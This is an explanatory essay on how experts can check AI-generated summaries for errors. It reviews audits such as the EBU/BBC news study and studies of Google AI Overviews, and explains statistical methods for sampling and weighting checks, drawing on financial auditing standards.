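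A summary's gist can also depend on small words about cause, scope and strength. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of how well AI models support clinical claims with quotations, has separate labels for claims that turn a weaker link into a cause, extend a result to a wider population or state it more strongly than the quotation does. An expert who checks only names and numbers will miss all three kinds of error.

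A simple test is to correct the detail and ask whether the reader would believe or do anything different. The answer depends on the reader, as it did with the wrong figure for Pop Mart's shares.

This is why an expert judging whether a summary is fit to use should weight errors by their effect on the reader. Suppose one summary has three harmless errors in ten checked details, and another has a single error that reverses the conclusion. By a plain count, the first is three times as bad. Under Zhou and colleagues' scoring for financial answers, the first loses 9 points and the second loses 25.

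The expert should weight errors by the purpose of the person who will rely on the summary, which may not be the expert's own. Tim's indifference to the article about his business shows what can go wrong otherwise. The expert should also keep an unweighted count of errors, because it is evidence of how accurately the system copies details. A system that writes 421 for 412 may also write 81 for 18, and an expert who ignores the first error because it is harmless loses a reason to look for the second.

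## How often do AI summaries err when experts check them?

Audits of AI summaries and answers have found error rates from about 1.5% to 81%. The lowest is the share of sentences in a set of medical summaries that clinicians marked as made up, and the highest is the share of news answers in which journalists found any fault, even a minor one. Most of the difference comes from what the researchers counted and who checked.

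### The broadcasters' study

The best-known figure from expert judges is 45%, from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), a joint study with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions, including "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. With each question, they asked the assistant to use their broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The assistants were answering questions rather than summarizing a supplied text, but they often had to condense several news reports to do so.

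271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. The main percentages exclude another 353 answers to optional local questions, which bring the total above 3,000. The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An accuracy issue was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

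The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). They found at least one issue, significant or minor, in 81% of answers.

The 45% can include answers that were entirely true but had a significant sourcing issue, because the assistant gave no links or linked to a page that didn't support what it said. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the others, which raised the overall figure. Without Gemini, about 34% of answers had a significant issue of any kind. But Gemini did best on general factual accuracy, excluding quotations. Journalists found significant inaccuracies in 14% of its answers, compared with 16% to 20% for the other three.

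Many of the inaccuracies were out-of-date facts. Three assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. In an answer about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a 2006 BBC article. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had a significant problem with those quotes. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity apparently invented two quotations and rewrote a third.

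Error rates also varied a lot by question. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The organizers chose questions that audiences had searched for and that most of the broadcasters had covered, without regard to difficulty. A list with more questions like the World Cup one would have produced a much lower headline figure.

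Project teams at each broadcaster rechecked every significant issue, which should have removed many false alarms. Answers that the journalists had passed got less scrutiny, so any errors the journalists missed probably went undetected.

### Did the assistants improve?

The BBC had run a smaller study of the same four assistants in December 2024, and its own results improved between the two rounds. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. The sampling error on that difference is about 8 percentage points either way, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The share with significant accuracy issues fell only from 31% to 25%, which could easily be chance.

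Two changes in the method make the improvement harder to interpret. The first round used paid versions of three assistants and the second used free ones, which should have made the second round's results worse. But the organizers of the second round had to choose their questions further in advance, which should have improved the results because fewer questions were about breaking news, a subject assistants handle badly.

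All of these assistants have since changed. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in the study, with GPT-5. The 45% figure fairly describes free assistants in mid-2025 but is little guide to the ones people use now. When the EBU was calling for stronger AI regulation in July 2026, the trade site Advanced Television still repeated the figure in its report on the campaign, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

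Broadcasters also have an interest in the result. They compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the study's foreword includes a call for more control over how AI companies use their content. The EBU (2025) announced that it and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. This interest is a good reason to look closely at the study's definitions, especially the decision to count a missing link as heavily as a false statement. It is a weaker reason to doubt the individual errors, since anyone can check facts such as Pope Francis's death.

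### Google's AI Overviews

Journalists in the EBU study reported that checking a single answer properly could take several hours. Researchers with thousands of texts to check therefore usually have an AI model check them, while people verify a sample of its judgments.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used this method on the summaries Google shows above its search results. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026 they entered 55,393 trending searches and collected 7,583 Overviews. More than half of these were about sports or entertainment. The AI model Grok 4.1 Fast split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the text of the pages the Overview cited.

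It found that 11.0% of the claims, or about one in nine, lacked proper support. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and gave conflicting information on 1.4%. For example, one Overview described Artemis II as a mission to orbit the Moon, but its source said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. At least one claim lacked proper support in 58% of Overviews, compared with the 78% expected if errors were independent.

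Two people relabeled 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98, so Grok seems to have applied the labels well. A larger problem is that the researchers couldn't collect posts from sites such as YouTube and Facebook for Grok to compare the claims with, so a claim that came from a video looked unsupported. If every doubtful claim in an Overview that cited such a site was supported there, the rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Weather forecast pages had also often changed by the time the researchers saved them. In the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, only 48% of claims appeared to have support.

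This audit measured faithfulness but not truth, while a test by the AI company Oumi, which *The New York Times* reported on in April 2026, measured both. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Oumi examined 4,326 Overviews and rated 85% accurate when Google used Gemini 2 and 91% accurate after the switch to Gemini 3. But more than half of the accurate answers linked to pages that didn't fully support them.

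In the most recent of these audits, *Does the Citation Matter?* (September 2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google and got an Overview for 96% of them. They used Oumi's checking software, HallOumi, to compare statements with the pages cited for them. After correcting for the software's known mistakes, they estimated that the cited pages supported 57% of these statements, with a range of 45% to 69%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of its cited pages recommended.

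So the unsupported share was about 43%. Xu and colleagues had found 5% for health, their best category, in the same product five months earlier. It is unlikely that Google's summaries got eight times worse over one summer. Several differences in method could have contributed:

- Xu and colleagues had only 74 health Overviews, which came from trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues used questions from a test of medical AI, averaging 44 words, and many of them were difficult.
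- Xu and colleagues split sentences into single claims, while Agnoli and colleagues judged longer statements. If a statement contains two claims, a 5% error rate per claim becomes about 10% per statement, so this can explain only a small part of the gap.
- HallOumi is strict. In a sample of 100 statements, it found support for 54% and human coders found support for 67%.

Running both methods on the same Overviews would show how much each difference matters. Until someone does, neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often health Overviews go beyond their sources.

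Agnoli and colleagues also measured whether the advice was right. Physicians had written criteria for each question that gave points for what a good answer should include and deducted points for errors. The AI model GPT-4.1 graded the Overviews against these criteria. On an earlier set of examples, its grades agreed with physicians' grades slightly more than the physicians' grades agreed with one another. The Overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness.

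Of the accuracy points that the Overviews lost, 89% were for leaving something out and 11% were for stating something incorrect, so the 46% figure does not mean that 46% of the advice was wrong. The physicians' list also favored long answers, and the Overviews were fairly short.

The grader found errors much more often when it checked for specific ones. When the criterion was only that the answer contain no factually incorrect information, 93% of Overviews passed. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. On these questions, 22% of Overviews made at least one such claim. Among those that had passed the general check, 28% did. An expert who asks only whether anything is wrong will probably miss errors they would catch by checking for the most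 likely mistakes one at a time.

The researchers found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an Overview and how accurate and complete it was. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. Whether the cited pages support a statement in a health Overview is therefore a poor guide to whether the advice is wrong or the answer as a whole is right. One possible explanation is that the model answers mostly from what it learned in training and attaches links afterward, but the study couldn't test this.

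### Medical and legal summaries

Medical researchers have also audited summaries of supplied documents, which are closer to the cardiologist's case. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of the records of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. Williams instructed the models to use only the information in the trial record.

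A single annotator, whose expertise the paper doesn't specify, scored 51 of the summaries on six qualities, using whole numbers from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average for avoiding unsupported claims was 1.55, so at least 45% of the summaries must have received the lowest score on that quality. Factual accuracy averaged 2.29 and the handling of statistics 2.73.

Software scored all 1,800 summaries, but its scores had almost no correlation with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims (−0.06). The finding about unsupported claims is therefore based on one person's judgment of 51 summaries, and it concerns whether the summaries were faithful to their sources, not whether their claims were true.

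An older study that Williams cites gives a much lower figure. Elham Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences in AI-written medical summaries, and the clinicians marked 1.47% (about 190) as hallucinated. They considered 44% of those (about 84) major, meaning that they could affect a patient's diagnosis or care.

The two studies' rates differ partly because they use different units. At 1.47% per sentence, a ten-sentence summary would contain a hallucination about 14% of the time. That is still far below 45%, so differences in the definitions, the models or the judges must also contribute to the gap.

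An AI judge's verdicts can be misleading if nobody checks them. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, the AI model Mistral gave 23 of 103 summaries less than full marks for faithfulness. The researchers reread all 23 and found that the usual problem was a failure to follow instructions, rather than the hallucinations or factual errors they had mostly expected. Mistral had marked one summary down for giving a date as "Nov 21st" when the record had "Nov 21st, 2025". Reporting Mistral's verdicts unchecked would have meant reporting errors in 22% of the summaries.

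In Das and colleagues' tests on law, a small Llama model's share of faulty claims on a national civil code was about 12 times GPT-5's share on EU data protection law.

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Audit | AI system | Who judged | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | Four free assistants, May–June 2025 | Journalists | Answer | 45% had a significant issue; 20% had a significant accuracy issue |
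| Asgari and colleagues | Medical summaries, published 2025 | Clinicians | Sentence | 1.47% hallucinated |
| Williams | Three models, 2026 | One annotator | Summary | At least 45% had a clear unsupported claim |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Claim | 11.0% lacked support |
| Search Engine Roundtable, on Oumi's test | AI Overviews with Gemini 3 | Oumi | Answer | 9% inaccurate |
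| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, September 2026 | HallOumi | Cited statement | About 43% lacked support |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, September 2026 | GPT-4.1, with physicians' criteria | Answer | 22% made an error that physicians had named |

Only the first two rows report verdicts by people with clear expertise in the subject, and both describe systems from 2025 or earlier.

### How often would a person get it wrong?

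In July 2026 the researcher Anders Sandberg objected that studies of this kind lack a human error rate on the same task. None of the audits in the table has one. If journalists had answered the EBU's 30 questions, other journalists would have found faults in some of those answers too.

How much human error rates matter depends on the decision. Someone about to act on a health Overview needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, and a doctor's error rate doesn't change that. But a hospital deciding whether AI should take over summaries from its staff needs to know how often the staff make mistakes.

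*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) is the broadest recent study comparing human and AI summaries of the same texts. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues took five collections of texts that already had human-written summaries, including very long documents, science papers and European laws in 24 languages. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models summarize the same texts. Three people rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it.

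The raters ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the collection. On five-point scales, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the AI summaries for faithfulness and informativeness, but slightly lower than GPT-5.4's and Claude's for coherence.

The models' training data may have included the published human summaries, which would have helped the models. So Liu and colleagues also commissioned new human summaries, and the human advantage grew.

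Liu and colleagues also ran four automatic fact-checking tools, which split the summaries into claims and looked for outside evidence. Human summaries scored higher than AI summaries with all four tools, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. Some earlier studies had found AI summaries more consistent with the facts, which Liu and colleagues suggest was because those studies compared summaries only with the source text. Human writers often add background from their own knowledge, and a checker that uses only the source will mark it as made up. In the team's science collection, human summaries scored below the models' average when the tools used only the source, but their scores recovered when the tools could use outside evidence.

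This is useful evidence against the idea that people would do just as badly, but it has two important limits. The raters were crowd workers, who may miss errors that a specialist would see. The ratings of 4.2 and 3.9 also measure how good the raters thought the summaries were, not how many mistakes each one contained.

In a smaller study, *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, ten specialists wrote summaries of research, and reviewers compared each one with summaries by Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The human summaries scored slightly higher, though not on every measure. Reviewers ranked the specialist's summary first 52% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random.

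The reviewers also correctly guessed which summary was human in 32 of 50 attempts. The blinding was therefore far from perfect, and some reviewers may have favored a colleague. One reviewer who identified the human summary thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dosing ranges. The models were old by 2026, and a newer one might well have closed a gap this small.

In Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison with experts' summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, the experts also overgeneralized less than the AI models. These studies suggest that careful human writers were still somewhat more faithful than AI models up to early 2026, but they didn't test careless writers. The specialists knew they were taking part in a study, and an assistant summarizing a report at the end of a long day may do much worse.

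A search engine is sometimes a better comparison than a human writer, because most people who ask a chatbot about the news would otherwise have used a search engine. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and the rating company NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked these stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

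### Are AI assistants as accurate as newspapers?

Journalists found significant issues in 45% of AI answers, and in surveys, people named in American newspaper stories found objective errors in 48% of the stories. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that AI assistants are about as reliable as newspapers, or slightly better.

| | AI assistants, 45% | American newspapers, 48% |
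|---|---|---|
| Text | An answer to a question | A local news story |
| Judge | A journalist who could check the whole answer | A person in the story, who knew only part of it |
| What counted | Significant issues only, including missing sources and context | Any objective error, down to a misspelled name |
| Texts judged | Nearly all of them | About two-thirds of those sent out |

The two figures can't be compared, if only because they count different problems. A newspaper story with one misspelled name counts toward the 48%, but an AI answer with the same mistake probably wouldn't count toward the 45%. But an accurate AI answer without links does count toward the 45%, while newspaper stories have no links to check.

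The EBU's detailed results allow a somewhat closer match. Journalists found minor or significant problems with general accuracy, excluding sourcing and context, in 1,304 of the 2,709 answers, which is coincidentally also 48%.

Even this match doesn't show that assistants and newspapers are equally accurate. Neither study counted claims, and the texts probably differed in length. If the average answer made 13 claims, as Google's Overviews did, and the average newspaper story made 40, the same 48% would mean that the assistants got about three times as large a share of their claims wrong. The newspaper stories probably also contained more errors than their sources reported, because each source could check only part of a story. And the reporters had to gather facts through interviews, often on a deadline, while the assistants could draw on finished news reports.

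The EBU report argues that media organizations, unlike AI assistants, have "robust processes to identify, acknowledge and correct" their errors. Maier found that ten American newspapers corrected very few of their flawed stories, which gives some reason to doubt this. That study covered newspapers two decades ago, not public broadcasters, but the broadcasters give no correction rate of their own.

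A fair comparison would start by having journalists and AI systems answer the same questions, or summarize the same documents, at the same length and with access to the same sources. The organizers would record how long the journalists had, because journalists given ten minutes would have a very different error rate from those given two days.

The judges would not know who wrote each text. They would mark each claim as true or false and as supported or unsupported, rate how much each error mattered, and list important omissions. Including some texts that had already been checked would show how often the judges catch errors and how often they flag claims that have none. Reporting errors both per claim and per text would keep differences in length from deciding the result.

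The EBU study already had most of what it would need to compare AI answers with human ones: questions, trained judges, a rating guide and several hundred journalists. It mainly lacked the human answers. To reliably detect a gap between, say, 45% and 35%, the organizers would need about 370 answers from each side, and somewhat more because many would answer the same question. With 30 questions, that is about 13 human answers per question.

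## How many details should an expert check, and how should they be picked?

The EBU had 271 journalists to judge its answers, but an expert working alone may have only an hour. What the expert learns depends on which details they check, how many they check, and how many summaries those details come from. The aim is to estimate the error rate among details the expert could check, leaving aside claims that no available expert can check.

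### Drawing details at random

Most people check the details that catch their eye. Suppose a cardiologist has a batch of AI summaries with 100 checkable details, 8 of which are wrong. Five of the 20 details that look odd are wrong, as are 3 of the 50 unremarkable ones. All 30 details about famous trials are right.

Details often look odd because they are wrong, so if the cardiologist checks the 20 odd-looking ones, they will find an error rate of 25%, about three times the true rate. If they instead check the 30 about famous trials, because each takes only a few seconds, they will find no errors. AI models probably make fewer mistakes about facts that appear in thousands of documents. Both estimates are badly off, even though the cardiologist judges every checked detail correctly.

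A random draw avoids both problems. The cardiologist splits the summaries into single claims, numbers the checkable ones from 1 to 100, uses a random number generator to pick 20, and checks all 20, even the dull ones. The result will vary between draws, but it won't tend to be too high or too low.

The cardiologist should also decide in advance how many details to check. Suppose 5% of details are wrong, and the cardiologist checks one after another until they find an error, then estimates the error rate as one divided by the number checked. This estimate will average about 16%, because an early error produces a very high rate (50% if it comes on the second check). They should write down the details that turn out to be right as well, because three mistakes in 10 details is a much higher error rate than three in 200.

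The cardiologist would need a random number generator because details picked without thinking may be a biased sample. Financial auditors call this kind of picking haphazard selection. Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 22* (2001) describes an experiment in which 142 accounting students used it to choose items from simulated inventory bins and vouchers. The size and location of the items influenced their choices. Some experts had recommended doubling the sample to offset this kind of bias, but larger samples were biased in much the same way.

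*Haphazard Sampling* (2013) covers three more experiments, in which people picked entries from lists, a task much closer to picking claims from a summary. The researchers expected people to save effort, spread their choices around and respond to how the entries looked. The samples differed from random ones in several ways.

### What a few checks can show

The cardiologist in the first example found one error in eight details, an observed error rate of 12.5%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true error rates reasonably compatible with that result. If many people repeated the check on fresh samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

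The method that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 works well for small samples. If *x* of *n* details are wrong, the observed rate is *p̂* = *x*/*n*. Wilson's interval contains every true rate *p* that lies close enough to it:

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one, and about 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors. Solving for *p* gives the two ends of the interval, with *z* = 1.96:

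(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For one error in eight, the interval runs from 2% to 47%. The system could be very accurate or wrong almost half the time.

The textbook margin of error is simpler because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate, but it does badly here. It gives a range from −10% to 35%. If the cardiologist had found no errors, the margin would have been zero, even though eight correct details can't prove that the system never makes mistakes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested this method on simulated AI evaluations with known true rates. Even with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's intervals did better, and so did a simple Bayesian method, which gives 3% to 48% for the cardiologist's result.

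A check that finds no errors needs only a short calculation. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent details are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is about 26% for 10 details and about 10% for 30. Dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer for all but the smallest samples.

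| Details checked | 95% interval if one in eight is wrong | Highest rate compatible with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2–47% | 31% |
| 16 | 3–36% | 17% |
| 40 | 5–26% | 7% |
| 80 | 7–22% | 4% |
| 400 | 10–16% | 0.7% |

Halving the width of the intervals takes about four times as many checks. Forty details are enough to tell a poor system from a good one, but not a good one from a very good one.

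*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends Wilson's interval for yes-or-no results on 15 to 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15, so it would not have processed the cardiologist's eight. That cutoff is partly a judgment call, but it is stricter than common practice. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks reported any statistics.

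All these intervals describe how often the system gets such details wrong in general. The eight details themselves need no estimate, because the cardiologist checked them all and found one wrong.

When someone can't check all of a particular summary, checking a random sample of its claims is a good way to estimate its error rate, but it can easily miss a particular error. Suppose they draw 10 of its 25 claims at random and find no errors. Up to five of the 25 could still be wrong, since a summary with five errors would pass this check about 6% of the time. If exactly one claim is wrong, the check will miss it 60% of the time.

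### A few details from many summaries

The formulas above assume that errors are independent, but errors cluster, so checking an eighth detail from a summary usually adds less information about the system than checking the first.

Statisticians measure how much errors cluster within summaries with the intraclass correlation, *r*. It is 0 if errors fall independently, and 1 if the details in each summary are either all right or all wrong. If a share *p* of all details are wrong, then once an expert finds one wrong detail in a summary, the chance that another detail in it is wrong is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). For example, if 5% of details are wrong overall and *r* is 0.2, the chance rises from 5% to 24%.

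An expert who checks *m* details from each summary can divide the total number of checks by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Suppose the expert checks eight details from each of five summaries, 40 in all, and *r* is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, so the 40 checks are worth only about 17 independent ones. If five of the 40 details were wrong, Wilson's interval would widen from 5–26% to about 4–35%. Spreading the same 40 checks over more summaries gives a more precise estimate:

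| Summaries | Details from each | Design effect | Worth in independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 2.4 | 17 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.6 | 25 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.2 | 33 |
| 40 | 1 | 1.0 | 40 |

At this value of *r*, no summary can be worth more than five independent checks (1/*r*), however many details the expert checks in it.

The value 0.2 is an assumption, and real values vary widely. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines three AI tests that contain clusters of related questions, such as several about the same passage. It compares ordinary standard errors with ones that account for this clustering. On one reading test, the correct standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one. Squaring that ratio gives the design effect, and the results for the three tests imply values of *r* from about 0.1 to 0.5.

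Those are test questions rather than claims in a summary. The legal answers that Das and colleagues checked are a closer comparison. If error rates vary between answers in a standard way (a beta distribution), the gap between predicted and observed error rates in those answers corresponds very roughly to an *r* of 0.03 for GPT-5 and 0.3 for the small Llama model. Clustering would then hardly matter for GPT-5 but would matter a lot for Llama.

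An expert with only five summaries can't measure *r* reliably. Bowyer and colleagues found that even standard errors adjusted for clustering gave unreliable intervals on small samples. It is safer to try a few plausible values of *r* and see whether the conclusion changes.

With more summaries, the expert can calculate an error rate for each one and analyze those rates. This avoids treating related details as independent but discards some information. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged the points that AI and human reviewers had made about research papers. The evidence that the top-rated human reviewer was more often correct than GPT-5.2 was borderline when the researchers analyzed averages for each paper (p = 0.046), but much stronger when they analyzed every point and let papers differ in difficulty (p < 0.001).

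One detail from each of 40 summaries is the best use of 40 checks, but not always the best use of an afternoon, because the expert has to find and open a new source document every time. If starting on a new summary takes *c* times as long as checking one more detail, the most efficient number of details per summary is about

*m* = √(*c*(1 − *r*)/*r*)

If *r* is 0.2, an expert who needs 10 minutes to start on a summary and 5 minutes to check each detail should check about three details per summary. Checking eight would make sense only if starting on a summary took about 16 times as long as checking a detail.

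To judge the system, an expert should usually check a few details in each of many summaries. Before relying on a particular summary, though, they should check as much of it as they can.

### Correcting for the expert's mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the expert's verdicts are right. If we know the expert's detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f* from tests on claims with known answers, we can work backward from the share of details the expert marked as wrong. That share is *dp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so the true error rate is

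*p* = (share marked − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

If an expert marks 10% of details as wrong, catches 70% of errors and wrongly marks 2% of correct details, the estimated error rate is (0.10 − 0.02)/(0.70 − 0.02), or about 12%. Out of 1,000 details, about 118 would be wrong. The expert would catch 82 of those, miss 36, and wrongly mark 18 correct details, for a total of 100 marks.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers. The paper's confidence interval also allows for uncertainty about the grading model's accuracy.

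That uncertainty can be large. Suppose the 10% came from 10 marks on 100 details. If we knew the expert's two rates exactly, the corrected interval would run from about 5% to 23%. But if we had estimated them by giving the expert 50 wrong claims, of which they caught 35, and 50 correct ones, of which they marked one, the interval would run from 0% to about 24% by Lee and colleagues' formula. One false alarm in 50 doesn't rule out a much higher false-alarm rate, so all 10 marks might be false alarms and the system might make no errors at all.

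The estimate is quite sensitive to how often the expert marks correct details as wrong. If the expert did this for 5% of correct details instead of 2%, the estimate would fall from 12% to 8%. If the expert never did it, the estimate would rise to 14%. When most details are right, a test of the expert should therefore include more correct details than wrong ones.

Where the rates come from also matters. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. For the judge Mistral Large, *d* − *f* was 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's, little better than the 0 expected from random marking. The correction divides by *d* − *f*, so it magnifies any mistake in the two rates when the judge is poor. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with rates measured on only one of them led to the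 confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better. Likewise, an expert's record on colleagues' drafts may be a poor guide to how many errors they catch in AI summaries.

An expert can also work together with an AI judge. The AI judge checks every claim, the expert checks a random sample, and the difference between them on that sample shows how to adjust the AI's total. In its simplest form, this method, called prediction-powered inference, uses the formula

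estimate = expert's rate in the sample + (AI's rate overall − AI's rate in the sample)

Suppose an AI judge marks 8% of 1,000 claims as errors. In a random sample of 40 of those claims, the AI marks two (5%) and an expert marks four (10%). The estimated error rate for all 1,000 claims is 10% + (8% − 5%), or 13%. A refined version of this method gives the AI's verdicts less weight when they agree poorly with the expert's.

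The method requires a random sample of the expert's checks and treats the expert's verdicts as correct. Arawjo finds that the benefit is modest. With a fairly good AI judge, whose scores have a squared correlation of 0.4 with the human ones, each human check counts for about as much as 1.5 checks without the judge. Arawjo advises against using the judge if the squared correlation is below 0.2.

### A running check on a newsroom

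In 2011 Stray, who then worked at the Associated Press, proposed that newsrooms measure their own accuracy by continuously checking a random sample of their stories. Source surveys are slow and expensive, and each one covers a few newspapers at a single point in time. A newsroom could instead check each sampled story by asking its sources or by assigning a reporter who hadn't worked on it. One person could check a couple of stories a day, and the results would give a regular estimate of the newsroom's error rate.

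In Stray's example, a newsroom publishes 1,000 stories a month and checks 60. He gives the margin of error as about 10 percentage points either way, or 6 points for three months of data, at 95% confidence. These margins are too small. If half of the stories contain an error, the margin for one month is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/60) × √(940/999) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 points. The last factor allows for the fact that the newsroom has checked 60 of its 1,000 stories and so has fewer left to guess about. For three months the margin is about 7 points. Stray's figures match the formula for 90% confidence, so he may have used the wrong multiplier. To get the margin down to 10 points, the newsroom would need to check about 88 stories a month, or three a day instead of two.

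Stray's post includes an invented chart on which the error rate falls from about 50% to 35% in a year, and he calls the improvement statistically significant. With 60 stories a month, the margin of error on the change from the first month to the last would be about 17 points, so a 15-point fall could be due to chance. The newsroom would have to compare the first three months with the last three, which would reduce the margin to about 10 points.

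Stray also wanted newsrooms to plot the number of errors they corrected against the estimated number they had made, which would be much more informative than a count of corrections alone. Rosenberg (2011), in *‘There’s No Problem!’ Newsrooms in Denial About Rampant Errors*, welcomed Stray's "refreshingly analytical, data-driven perspective". Stray doubted that newsrooms would quickly adopt a system showing readers that half of their stories contained an error.

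An organization that uses AI summaries could adopt the same system more easily, since no reporter's reputation is at stake. It could have an expert check two randomly chosen summaries a day. The number of checks needed would hardly depend on how many summaries the organization produced, because 60 checks out of 10,000 summaries give almost the same margin of error as 60 out of 1,000.

### What financial auditors do

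Auditors face a similar problem when they have to decide whether a company's accounts are right without checking every invoice. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires auditors planning a sample to consider the "tolerable misstatement", which is the largest total error they could accept without the financial statements being seriously wrong.

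Auditors should then individually check any item, such as an invoice, that is so large that a mistake in it could exceed the tolerable misstatement. They sample from the rest and scale up the errors they find. In the standard's example, an auditor checks every twentieth item in a list of 1,000, finds $3,000 of overstatement in those 50 items, and projects $60,000 for the whole list.

Some auditors sample invoices in proportion to their dollar value. They treat every dollar in the accounts as a separate item, draw dollars at random, and check the invoices that contain them. A $10,000 invoice is then 100 times as likely to be picked as a $100 one. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022) notes that this directs effort to the larger items and can reduce the number of checks.

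An expert can treat the claims in AI summaries the same way. Suppose a hospital wants to audit AI summaries of drug trials. Its experts would first check every claim that could harm a patient if it were wrong, such as a maximum dose. They could then weight each remaining claim, say 4 if an error would mislead a doctor about how well a drug works and 1 if it would do little damage, and sample claims in proportion to their weights.

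Suppose a fifth of the remaining claims have a weight of 4 and the rest have a weight of 1. About half of the draws will then fall on the heavy claims. If the experts make 40 draws and find one error among 20 heavy claims and four among 20 light ones, the error rate across draws is 12.5%. This estimates the share of the total weight that belongs to wrong claims, which is equivalent to the auditor's share of dollars. The estimated share of all claims that are wrong is higher, because the sample contains a disproportionate number of heavy claims, which had fewer errors. It is one-fifth of 5% plus four-fifths of 20%, or 17%.

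Unlike the amount printed on an invoice, the weights depend on the experts' judgment, so the experts should set them before checking anything. They should also set the tolerable error rate beforehand, because someone who has seen the result may be tempted to choose a limit that the system meets.

The PCAOB gives an example of such a limit for tests of whether a company's staff follow its procedures. If the tolerable failure rate is 5% and the auditor finds no failures in 60 items, the auditor may conclude that the true rate is probably below 5%. This agrees with the bound for no errors, which is 4.9% for 60 checks. If the auditor finds two or more failures, they may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is too high. The example doesn't cover a single failure, but a system with a true rate of exactly 5% would produce one or none about 19% of the time, so an auditor who finds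 one failure can't conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%.

A test that allows no errors can also reject a good system. A system that gets only 1% of details wrong would fail a 60-detail test about 45% of the time. The hospital could instead check more details and allow some errors. Finding no more than one error in 93 details, or two in 124, also supports a limit of 5%, and the same system would pass those tests about 76% and 87% of the time, respectively.

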